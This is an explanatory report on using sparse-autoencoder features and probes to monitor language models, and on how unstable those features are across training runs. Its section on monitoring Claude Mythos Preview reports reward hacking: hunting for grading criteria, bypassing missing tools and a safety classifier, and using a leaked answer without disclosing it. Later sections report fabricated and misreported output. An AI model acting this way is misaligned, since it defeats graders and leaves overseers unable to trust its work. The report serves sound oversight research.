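# Reliable feature detectors for AI safety monitoring, and the case for using several at once

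## How monitors use features inside a model

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and the last of them determine what comes next. An activation monitor is a safety system that reads some of the intermediate numbers while the model works. It raises an alarm when they contain a pattern that its builders have linked to a danger, such as deception or help with a weapon. Someone reading only the text can miss such dangers. For example, a model may report the results of a test it never ran, with nothing in the wording to show that the results are made up.

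Builders find the patterns in two main ways. They can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which produces a large dictionary of patterns without anyone deciding in advance what to look for, and then search the dictionary for useful ones. Or they can choose one concept first, collect examples of it, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise it.

### Activations and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In a large model it has thousands of entries, which researchers loosely call neurons. Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions across many neurons.

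A toy model with only two neurons shows the difficulty. Suppose it represents three concepts:

- "files", with direction (1, 0)
- "grading", with direction (0, 1)
- "hunting for the answer key", with direction (0.6, 0.8)

We can't tell from the first neuron alone which feature is active. If it reads 3, the text may be about files, at strength 3, or the model may be searching for the answer key, at strength 5, since 5 × 0.6 is also 3.

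### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common form. Write h for the activation. An encoder turns it into a list of coefficients, and a decoder uses the coefficients to rebuild the activation:

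z = f(h)

ĥ = b + Dz

The columns of the matrix D are the directions, z holds one coefficient for each direction, and b is a constant offset. In the simplest designs, the encoder multiplies h by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature is one direction together with the rule that decides when its coefficient is above zero. The whole set of features is called the dictionary, and it usually has many more features than the activation has neurons.

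Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Ω(z)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With an L1 penalty, Ω(z) is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A TopK SAE instead gets its sparsity by keeping the K largest coefficients for each activation and setting the rest to zero.

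For the toy model's activation h = (3, 4), with b = 0, a TopK encoder with K = 1 measures how well h matches each direction and keeps only the best match.

| Feature | Direction | Match with h | Coefficient kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| files | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| grading | (0, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| hunting for the answer key | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. But "files" at 3 plus "grading" at 4 also gives (3, 4). An L1 penalty favors the option with the smaller sum of coefficients. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the single feature and 0.7 for the pair. The penalty also shrinks coefficients, a side effect that Lamsiyah and colleagues mention. Here a coefficient of 4.95 gives a total loss of 0.4975, slightly lower than the 0.5 at the correct value of 5.

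The toy example shows two problems for a monitor. First, the "files" feature is at zero even though the model is dealing with files, because the more specific feature is active in its place. Lamsiyah and colleagues call this absorption, and they warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent. Second, a dictionary with only "files" and "grading" would reconstruct (3, 4) without error but would have no feature for answer-key hunting, so low reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary has the feature a monitor needs.

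The loss also doesn't measure whether the learned directions are the ones that generated the data. Researchers test this by making artificial activations from known directions. The survey reports one such test with 128 true features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50. Because the data are synthetic, these results are little help in predicting how well a particular language-model SAE will do, but they show that changing a single setting can greatly affect recovery.

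### The probe

A probe computes a weighted sum of the neurons and compares it with a threshold t:

s = w · h + c, with an alarm if s > t

The weights w come from labelled examples. A simple method is to average the activations from texts that show the concept, then subtract the average from similar texts that do not. Suppose answer-key hunts average (3, 4) in the toy model, while harmless conversations about grading average (1, 4). The difference is w = (2, 0). With c = 0, a typical hunt scores 6 and a typical harmless conversation scores 2, so t = 4 separates them. But an ordinary conversation about files, at (3, 0), also scores 6. Because the harmless examples included no such conversation, the probe learned to detect files instead of the hunt.

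Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this recipe to detect evaluation awareness, the state in which a model's activations suggest that it represents its situation as a test. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the document of test results that Anthropic published with the model, describes the examples used. The positive examples were prompts that openly framed the situation as a test, and the negative ones described the same situation without that framing. Anthropic found the probe somewhat noisy, and the probe's scores agreed only weakly with those of another method for reading activations.

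This report calls a dictionary feature or a probe a "feature detector" when someone relies on its score to decide whether a concept is present. A later section covers what a probe gains by starting from labelled examples.

### Error rates, and why one percent is a lot

A detector's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it fails to flag, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a case lowers the false-positive rate but raises the miss rate.

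Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a May 2026 model, illustrates how far scores can overlap. Anthropic ran evaluation-awareness probes on its employees' real coding sessions and on simulated sessions modelled on real ones. The simulated sessions scored higher overall, but about 30% of them scored no higher than the median real session. A threshold at that median would miss about 30% of the simulated sessions and flag half of the real ones. The probes may not be the only cause of the overlap, since a good simulation might leave no trace of a test in the activations.

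Researchers often summarise a detector's performance in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC has the advantage of not depending on any threshold, but this is also a weakness when evaluating a monitor, because a monitor has to run at a particular threshold and dangerous cases are rare.

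Suppose a service handles ten million transcripts and one in 100,000 is dangerous, for a total of 100. A detector with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 90 of them, but it would also flag about 100,000 harmless transcripts. Roughly one alarm in 1,100 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, the review would take more than 8,000 hours, about four years of one person's work. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

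AUROC can hide this completely. One detector might score 99% of dangerous cases above every harmless case and the remaining 1% below every harmless case. Another might score every dangerous case above 99% of the harmless ones and below the other 1%. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. With a high threshold, the first catches 99% of dangerous cases with no false alarms. The second cannot catch any without flagging at least 1% of harmless traffic, so it is close to useless in the service above unless it is followed by a second check that takes little compute.

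### From a dictionary to an alarm

Building a monitor on a dictionary involves roughly these steps.

1. Engineers choose a layer, collect activations from a large body of text and train an SAE on them. The outcome depends partly on the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, and two runs that differ only in the seed can end with different features.
2. They label the features. The usual start is to look at the passages where a feature is most active and to write a short description.
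3. They choose which features to watch. They can search the labels, or they can write contrastive pairs (texts that match except that only one shows the concept) and take the features that respond to the difference.
4. They set a threshold for each feature, normally from its scores on a calibration set of ordinary transcripts.
5. They validate the result on fresh cases whose true status they know, and measure the miss rate and the false-positive rate.
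6. They run it. Activations go through the encoder, a program compares the coefficients with the thresholds, and alarms go to a further filter or to a person.
7. When the developer updates the model, they check the whole chain again, because the activations have moved.

Feature labels often get less scrutiny than they should. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate the evidence for a label as weak if it rests only on selected top examples, and as moderate if the label predicts activity on unseen texts, both those that should activate the feature and those that should not. Stronger evidence requires tests on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the concept without being instances of it, and a check that the label does not fit neighbouring features equally well. A monitor's builders also claim that the feature predicts misconduct, and for such claims their survey asks for further tests on new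 kinds of data and checks that no confounding factor explains the result.

As long as nobody retrains the SAE, the same activation gives the same coefficients every time. After retraining, feature 4,217 of the new dictionary has no connection with feature 4,217 of the old one, so engineers must either redo the labels, the watch list and the validation or find a counterpart for each old feature. Even with a counterpart, they cannot simply copy the threshold, because the scale of the coefficients depends on how the SAE normalises its directions.

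Changing the dictionary could do the most damage to the choice of features to watch. If the new dictionary has no feature for a concept, the monitor silently stops tracking that concept, and the reconstruction error may be as low as before. Similarly, engineers who train only one dictionary cannot tell whether a feature they failed to find is missing from the model or only from their dictionary. If the model is updated instead and the SAE is left unchanged, the SAE receives activations unlike those in its training data, and the old thresholds and error rates may no longer hold.

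### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic described one such monitor, which it used during training, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A persistent risk is reward hacking, where the model gets a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task, and training reinforces the exploit if nobody notices it.

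Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from post-training (the stage after the model has learned from its main body of text). An automated pipeline wrote contrastive pairs for a prepared list of concepts, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Staff used these pairs to find matching features, and added others they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

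Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each monitored feature's highest value in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if this maximum fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude then clustered the flagged transcripts and removed those where the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character. After another filter for notable or worrying conduct, people read the worst clusters. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor found, but it never used the features as a training signal. This matters because training on the features would reward any change that makes them less active, even if the bad behaviour remained.

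The percentile rule sets a flag rate, which is easy to misread as an error rate. Each feature flags about 1% of transcripts as long as new transcripts resemble the calibration set, whether half of them contain cheating or none do. With 20 features that fire independently, about 18% of transcripts would cross at least one threshold. Monitors therefore use the features to narrow the set of transcripts, and rely mostly on clustering and reading to tell misconduct from coincidence.

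Anthropic presents three episodes out of what it says were many more.

- The model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, and in the end it found the grading criteria. A feature with the label "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.
- The model had a task to complete in a web browser and lacked the tools for it. It opened the computer's application finder and used that to run shell commands. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active as it did so.
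- The model had to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug in the training set-up had left out the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

Emptying the files did solve the task. Anthropic worried that if training rewards a step the model internally represents as wrong, the model might apply the same lesson to other restrictions.

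These cases are good evidence that this kind of monitor can find conduct worth knowing about. They are much weaker evidence about its reliability, because chosen examples can't establish a miss rate or a false-positive rate. Anthropic's account of the method gives neither rate, nor the number of transcripts sampled or flagged.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic used the same tools to examine single transcripts. In one coding session, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer to its task. No worrying feature was active while it wrote the search, which is consistent with an honest accident. Features for cheating and for holding privileged information became active only after the answer appeared, and the model went on to use the answer without disclosing it. This timing fits the features' labels.

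In another session, which is harder to interpret, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, but a different tool for reading the model's internals suggested that the model represented its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. A monitor could therefore use these features to detect workarounds, but would raise false alarms if it used them to detect knowing deception.

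The company also tested the effect of changing a feature's strength. In one experiment, it took a transcript in which the model had searched for login credentials, and amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code" while the model continued. The model then searched much less, often because it flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate boost increased the bad behaviour, and only a stronger one led to refusals. A high value on such a feature can therefore precede either bad behaviour or a refusal, so an alarm based on it is not enough to show that the model is about to misbehave.

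Anthropic states several limits of its analyses. It ran them on various early versions of the model, which may behave differently from the final one. The effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during post-training. In at least one case, the SAE also seems to have lacked an important feature. The model had deleted a test file it had been told to leave alone, and the other reading tool showed signs of reasoning about a grader on about 10% of the tokens. The SAE had features for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, so a monitor relying on it would have had no feature for detecting that awareness. Anthropic suspects the SAE was too small to have learned one.

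### What changed in later system cards

Anthropic used the same method for Claude Opus 4.8, with the same concept list and percentile rule. Distress features led reviewers to transcripts in which the model switched back and forth between answers. Features for cheating and evaluation awareness led them to solutions that fit a narrow test case instead of the specification.

The company also worked in the other direction, starting from transcripts that were already under suspicion. It gave a Claude-based investigator access to the SAE features and told it to look for conflicts between the activations and the model's stated reasoning. In one transcript, a user asked the model to describe an image that was not there. The model made up a description without mentioning in its written reasoning that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" feature was active.

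The same card reports an experiment with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One part of an NLA, the activation verbalizer, translates an activation into a short description. The other reading tool in the Claude Mythos Preview sessions above was also a verbalizer. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic applied a verbalizer at fifty random tokens in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5% of the episodes, the descriptions pointed to reasoning about a grader that appeared neither in the prompt nor in the model's output. Anthropic called the results preliminary and said it did not trust the pipeline to give precise rates.

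By July the NLA had become the main tool in the published analysis. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, an investigator used an NLA to examine transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. In one transcript, the model noticed that it was charging the same receipt twice, and its visible reasoning said it would note the overlap. The NLA output at those tokens included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", and the final report contained the doubled total without any note. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the same procedure. The white-box sections of these two cards do not mention monitoring with SAE features, though this does not establish that Anthropic has stopped doing it.

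A monitor depends more on features when it uses them to choose which transcripts to review. In the April design, an active feature flagged a transcript for attention, so a missing or mislabelled feature could mean that nobody looked. In the July and September analyses, behavioural monitoring selected the transcripts and the internal readings helped to explain them. A bad reading there would affect only the explanation, though this approach cannot find misconduct that the behavioural monitors missed. Anyone building a monitor that selects transcripts by feature has to decide what must be true of a feature before it can trigger an alarm.

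## How much features change between training runs

One natural requirement for a reliable feature is that it reappears when engineers retrain the dictionary. A feature that doesn't may depend more on the random start of one training run than on the model. Several groups have measured how often features reappear, mostly by training dictionaries that differ only in the random seed. Their main figures range from about 2% to more than 80%, largely because they counted different things.

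### Comparing two dictionaries

A dictionary has no natural order, so researchers can't pair features by number. They have to search for features that resemble each other, and the usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, a random direction's best match among 16,384 other random directions has a cosine of about 0.14.

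There are two common ways to pair features. Suppose run A learned the directions A1 = (1, 0) and A2 = (0.6, 0.8), while run B learned B1 = (0.8, 0.6) and B2 = (0, 1). The cosines are:

| | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| A2 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature of run A with its closest counterpart in run B, so A1 and A2 are both matched to B1. One-to-one matching uses each feature of run B only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it matches A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, even though A2 is closer to B1, because the total is 1.60, compared with 0.96 for the alternative.

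The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying every possibility, but it is slow for large dictionaries. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, needed eight hours and over 300 GB of memory to pair two dictionaries of 131,000 features.

Researchers then need a threshold for counting two features as the same, and most use a cosine similarity of 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees). EleutherAI chose it after pairing features once by decoder direction and once by encoder weights. The threshold excluded over 99% of the features for which the two pairings disagreed. This is a sensible reason to choose 0.7, but it doesn't establish that two features with that similarity have the same function.

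### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features each on Pythia 160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. The dictionaries learned from the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer) over 8 billion tokens. Both runs used the same text in the same order, so only the seed differed. Paulo and Belrose paired features across the two dictionaries, once by encoder and once by decoder, and called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

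Only 42% of the features met this standard. The cosines formed two clusters, one high and one low, so most features had either a close counterpart or nothing similar. Two 131,000-feature dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model about fifty times larger, shared 30% of their features.

Adding more runs turned up some of the missing counterparts, but slowly. With nine dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this share levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would stay unique however many runs were added, though nine runs are not much to extrapolate from.

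Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unshared features are interpretable. They had a language model describe each feature, then checked whether the description predicted which new passages would activate it. Features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many of the unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was right 86.5% of the time. The feature it was matched with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a feature with an accurate description may be missing from the next run's dictionary.

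They attribute the variation to the loss having many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. The seed determines which one training ends up in. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space of activations, but that we shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

Overlap also depends on how engineers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls as the dictionary grows or K rises, and increases with training time. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, although L1 dictionaries tend to reconstruct activations less well. Earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 reported that more than 90% of features recurred.

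The choice of K can greatly affect how many features recur across runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, did three training runs on Pythia 70M at each of three values of K. After a billion tokens, the share of features with a match in both of the other runs was 64% at K = 64, 56% at K = 128, and 3% at K = 256. Most features in the K = 256 dictionaries never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% recurred.

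### A probability for each feature

An engineer with a list of features to watch needs to know about those particular features, and the overlap between two dictionaries is only an average. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each had 16,384 features, with K = 64, and saw the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature i in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

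p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a match) / 95

A feature's reappearance probability is the chance that it has a close match in another independently trained dictionary. Estimates averaged about 0.75, with a tall peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. When they compared types of SAE, 52% of the features in this kind of dictionary were stable and 10% were unstable. The other 38% fell in between, so the distribution peaks at both ends but still has many features in the middle.

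Features at the two extremes differ in how often they fire and what they respond to. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. The automatic descriptions of unstable features mostly concern spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Stable features more often respond to phrases or meanings, such as "no longer" and similar negations, or words that express uncertainty. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 88% accuracy on a test set of 100 features.

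To find out how much unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues masked them by setting their coefficients to zero. They masked four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often. Based on the rates above, four unstable features together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature, so this more than makes up for the difference.

Even so, masking unstable features only slightly reduced explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reconstructs. Masking stable features reduced it much more, even though far fewer were masked. The same pattern appeared in how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when the masked reconstructions were put back into it.

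This is encouraging for using a dictionary to summarise a model, but less so for building a monitor. Both tests average over ordinary text. A feature for a rare danger would be active on very little of that text, so masking the feature would hardly change either average, even if it detected the danger perfectly.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. As the budget grew, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off near 8%.

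The unstable share also varied widely between models and layers. In 16,384-feature dictionaries on GPT-2, it was 22% at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, it stayed at or below about 4% in every layer and dictionary size tested.

The effect of dictionary size also varied. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, going from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47%, but at layer 4 of GPT-2 the same change lowered it from 22% to 9%. The share would therefore be hard to predict for a frontier model's dictionary, which would be far larger than any of these.

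### Unstable features share a region

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether unstable features are just noise. For each run, they examined the subspace spanned by the unstable features' decoder directions, meaning all the directions that can be made by mixing them. The subspace from one run captured the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those of its own run, so the individual features change between runs but lie in largely the same subspace.

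The region is fairly large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions spreads over, was about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features.

A synthetic example shows how runs can agree on a region and still disagree on the features in it.

1. Gerasimov and colleagues fixed 100 true features in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane, which is a subspace of rank 2.
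2. They made each artificial activation by adding up eight of the 100 features, each at strength 1.
3. They trained several TopK dictionaries on these activations with different seeds.
4. They compared the dictionaries with each other and with the true features.

The eighty generic features reappeared in nearly every run, very close to their true directions, but the features for the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

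The difference comes from how easily other features can replace a missing one. Eight generic directions in 32 dimensions can't combine to make a ninth, so a dictionary that lacks the ninth makes an error whenever that direction occurs. In a plane, one or two other directions can often replace the missing one.

In the toy model from the previous section, the feature "files" is at (1, 0) and "hunting for the answer key" is at (0.6, 0.8). When both are present at strength 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). A dictionary can reconstruct it perfectly from the two true features, or from a single feature that points along (2, 1), with a coefficient of about 1.79. The single feature uses only one of the K places. The loss therefore doesn't push training towards the true pair, and runs with different seeds can end with different mixtures of the two features.

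Mixing within the plane can't fully explain a reappearance probability of 0.25, however. If a run learns four directions spaced evenly around the plane, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, and 45 degrees gives a cosine of 0.707, which is enough for a match. If every run covered the plane that well, features in the plane would always reappear. The runs must therefore learn few directions in the plane, bunch them together, or learn features that point partly out of it.

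Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that this mechanism can produce unstable features, and they leave open how many of the unstable features in real models come from it. In the synthetic case, they partly recovered the twenty true features from the dictionary's errors, but the procedure required knowing the number of features in advance.

### Reconstruction settles first

Engineers often stop training an SAE when its reconstruction error stops falling. Several studies from 2026 suggest that this is too early when individual features matter.

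*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, the smaller runs' reconstructions were already close to those of the reference, but their features were not. In a variant of the TopK design, 2% of features met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared feature at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

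Similarity scores also need a baseline, because even random dictionaries resemble each other a little. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated how similar random dictionaries should be and used that as the baseline. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but dictionaries from different seeds were then no more alike than random ones. Their average best cosine similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the baseline. This implies a baseline of about 0.30, so a raw score of 0.30 would indicate no more similarity than chance.

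Liu also studied training recipes that reset features that have stopped firing. In these runs, similarity rose sharply to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without resets, so measuring only at epoch 10 would have made the dictionaries look highly reproducible.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that, with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between different runs' decoder directions is still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training brings the directions closer together, but scores on tests of whether the features fire on the same inputs and have the same effects improve more slowly.

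Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two runs with enough data converge on the same features. The two most relevant conditions here are that training reaches the best solution and that there is only one best solution, apart from the order of the features. Training that gets stuck in a local optimum violates the first condition. Interchangeable mixtures, as in the plane, can violate the second, and then no amount of data will make the runs agree. The plateau near 8% in GPT-2 is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

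### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of dictionaries to learn which features are stable takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues tested whether one run is enough to identify them. They measured six easily computed statistics for each feature, including how often it fires, how strongly it fires, and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. A simple classifier used these statistics to predict whether the feature was stable. On Pythia 70M with K = 64, it reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone.

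The best single statistic for predicting stability was neighbor crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.816. Features in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while different runs could find different directions in a crowded region.

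In a crowded region, a feature might pass the 0.7 threshold by landing near an unrelated neighbour. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the features fire. Stable features and their matches fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the median for the second-best match was at most 0.03. The agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so the matches look genuine.

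The classifier also worked on models it wasn't trained on. On Pythia 410M it scored 0.819, close to the 0.831 of a classifier trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, but this rose to 0.772 when Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to fit GPT-2.

An engineer would have to solve a harder problem than the one this classifier was tested on. Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only some of the other runs, so the classifier just had to separate features that matched in all of them from features that matched in none. Most of their labels also came from only three seeds, all with the same data order, and a feature that reappears with a different seed might not reappear with a different data order.

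### What a match is worth

Two features can point in similar directions and still behave differently, because the encoder determines when each one is active. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in vision models. Li removed a feature's contribution from every part of an image and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with the feature's match from another run. The pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

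Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions. These figures cover every matched pair, including those with low cosines, so we can't infer the pass rate for pairs with cosines above 0.7.

Li's algebra gives some idea of it. At the layer where the SAE operates, the relative squared error of the match is

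1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely the coefficients of the two features agree from token to token, and r is the ratio of their overall strength. The error must be no more than 0.25 to pass. Suppose the two features fire in perfect proportion, so ρ = 1, but c is only 0.7. The error is then lowest at r = 0.7, where it is still 0.51. Passing requires the product of c and ρ to be at least 0.87.

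A cosine of 0.7 is therefore a loose standard for editing a model by removing features. For an alarm, the two features only have to fire on the same cases, and the correlation of 0.90 in Lim and colleagues' language models is encouraging. Even with that correlation, the two features could still put different transcripts above a 99th-percentile threshold.

### Why the percentages differ

The main figures look contradictory side by side.

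| Source | Dictionaries | What counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 features | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Same rule | 30% |
| EleutherAI | Pythia 160M, 32,768 features | Same rule, in an earlier blog post | 53% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Decoder cosine at least 0.7, averaged over 95 other runs | 75% |
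| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 features | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 50 million tokens against 500 million | Same partner by encoder and decoder, at any cosine | 83% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | The same pair | Same partner, both cosines above 0.7 | 29% |

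The last two rows describe the same pair of dictionaries. If the encoder and decoder only have to agree on a partner, 83% of features match, and adding the threshold cuts that to 29%. The threshold is useful because matched features can still respond to different things. Ghosh and colleagues describe a matched pair, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, in which one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

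The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared features with both methods, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods matched almost the same set of features.

The measured agreement between runs also depends on how researchers calculate it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the mean of the best cosines, the fraction of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the stricter shared fraction. The mean can rise when good matches improve, even if no new feature crosses the 0.7 threshold. Whether researchers counted features that never fire also made a difference in the K = 256 runs on Pythia 70M.

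Some of the gap is still unexplained. Paulo and Belrose found that 35% of the features in their Pythia 160M dictionaries appeared in only one of nine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries of the same size at layer 7 of the same model, and only about 10% of the features were unstable. Their rule ignored the encoder, and they used the residual stream (the running total that passes from layer to layer) instead of the output of an MLP. When Paulo and Belrose compared the two sites, dictionaries for MLP outputs overlapped more than those for the residual stream on GPT-2 and on SmolLM, another small model, but not on Pythia. The choice of site may explain part of the gap on Pythia, though it isn't clear how much. The 42% and the 53% seem to come from the same set-up, so differences of ten points between studies probably don't mean much.

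### A watch list of five features

Suppose a monitor uses five features and its engineers retrain the dictionary. If each feature has a 75% chance of reappearing in the new dictionary, independently of the others, the chance that all five reappear is 0.75⁵, or 24%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 77%. If the features tend to reappear or disappear together, the chance is higher, up to 75% in the first case and 95% in the second.

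The mean can be misleading when the distribution has two peaks. For example, two dictionaries could both have a mean recurrence probability of 0.75. In one, every feature has a 0.75 probability of recurring. In the other, three quarters of the features always recur and the rest never do. If engineers pick five features at random from either dictionary, the chance that all five recur in the next run is about 24%.

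The engineers see the difference when they retrain many times. With the first dictionary, the full list reappears in about 24 of 100 runs, and the missing features vary from run to run. Choosing other features wouldn't help, because all of them are equally likely to disappear. With the second, a given list reappears either in every run or in none, so the engineers could train one more dictionary, drop the features that don't reappear, and keep a list that always will.

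GPT-2 is between these two cases. With about 10% of features unstable, five random picks would include at least one unstable feature about 40% of the time. If the engineers use only stable features, all five recur at least 77% of the time, again assuming independence. But the engineers choose features that detect deception or reward hacking rather than picking at random, and if the only feature for deception is unstable, dropping it leaves the monitor unable to detect deception.

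## The view that dictionaries must first be made reproducible

One response to this variation is to improve SAE training until independent runs produce the same dictionary, and to give little weight to a feature from a single run until then. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue for a version of this view in *Position*. They write about interpretability research as a whole, and want researchers to treat consistency across runs as an essential test of an SAE, alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

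### Why convergence would matter

Suppose a research group reports that a feature helps a model do arithmetic. Another group trains its own SAE to check this, but if the feature isn't in the new dictionary, they can't test the claim. Song and colleagues argue that researchers can't build on each other's findings under these conditions. Features that recurred would also let researchers reuse and improve old labels when they train new dictionaries.

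Convergence also matters to outsiders, because a company may publish a dictionary and its labels but keep the training data private, so nobody else can read the passages behind a label. A feature that appears in many runs is then more credible, because it is less likely to be an artifact of one random start.

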